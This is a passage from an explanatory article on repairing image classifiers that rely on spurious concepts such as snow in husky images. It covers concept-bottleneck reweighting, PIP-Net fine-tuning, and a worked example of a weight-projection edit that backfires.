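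The method assumes that the removed concept's score measures that concept. If CLIP gives every husky a high "snow" score because huskies often appear in snow, reweighting will favour the huskies that are least typical according to CLIP, whatever the background. Researchers should therefore compare huskies with and without snow before retraining.

### Repairing the original network

Enouen and Galhotra retrained only the head of the CLIP bottleneck, keeping the image encoder frozen, but they fine-tuned all of PIP-Net, including the layers that compute the features. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 7.5 points, and its average accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.7%. These are improvements to the existing model, because PIP-Net was itself the classifier being corrected. However, its concepts were image patches, so the experiment didn't test text-defined concepts.

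Editing a bottleneck built on a ResNet-50 does not change the ResNet-50 itself. If a hospital prunes "breathing tube" from the bottleneck but keeps using the original network, its patients get the same diagnoses as before. The edit helps them only if the hospital replaces the network with the bottleneck and accepts any difference in accuracy.

A developer who wants to keep the ResNet-50 could still use CBDebug's reweighting. An alignment map can score the training images for a text-defined concept, and the developer can use those scores to weight the images when fine-tuning the whole network. Enouen and Galhotra say their framework can extend to explanations of ordinary networks, but they tested only bottlenecks. Reweighting also needs some examples of the rare combination, which the biased x-ray data lacked.

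It is also possible to edit the original head directly. For a class weight vector w and a concept vector v of length 1, the edited weights are

w′ = w − (w · v) v

This edit sets the class's sensitivity to the concept to zero. If the "husky" weights for fur and snow are (1, 2) and the snow vector is (0, 1), the edit changes the weights to (1, 0), which removes snow and leaves fur unchanged.

If the snow vector overlaps with fur, as in (0.6, 0.8), the same formula gives (−0.32, 0.24). The sensitivity to this vector is zero, but fur now lowers the "husky" logit. A husky on grass with features (3, 0) gets a logit of −0.96, while a short-haired dog in snow with features (1, 2) gets 0.16. The edited head ranks the wrong dog higher, although it would pass the sensitivity test.

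The developer can instead retrain the network with a penalty on the squared sensitivity, (∇z_k · v)², added to the usual classification loss. The network can adjust its other weights to preserve accuracy, and if the earlier layers also train, it can learn new features. But as the features change, v may stop representing snow, and the network could reduce the penalty by encoding snow in another direction. For a text-defined concept, the developer would therefore have to retrain the alignment map and recompute v during the repair.
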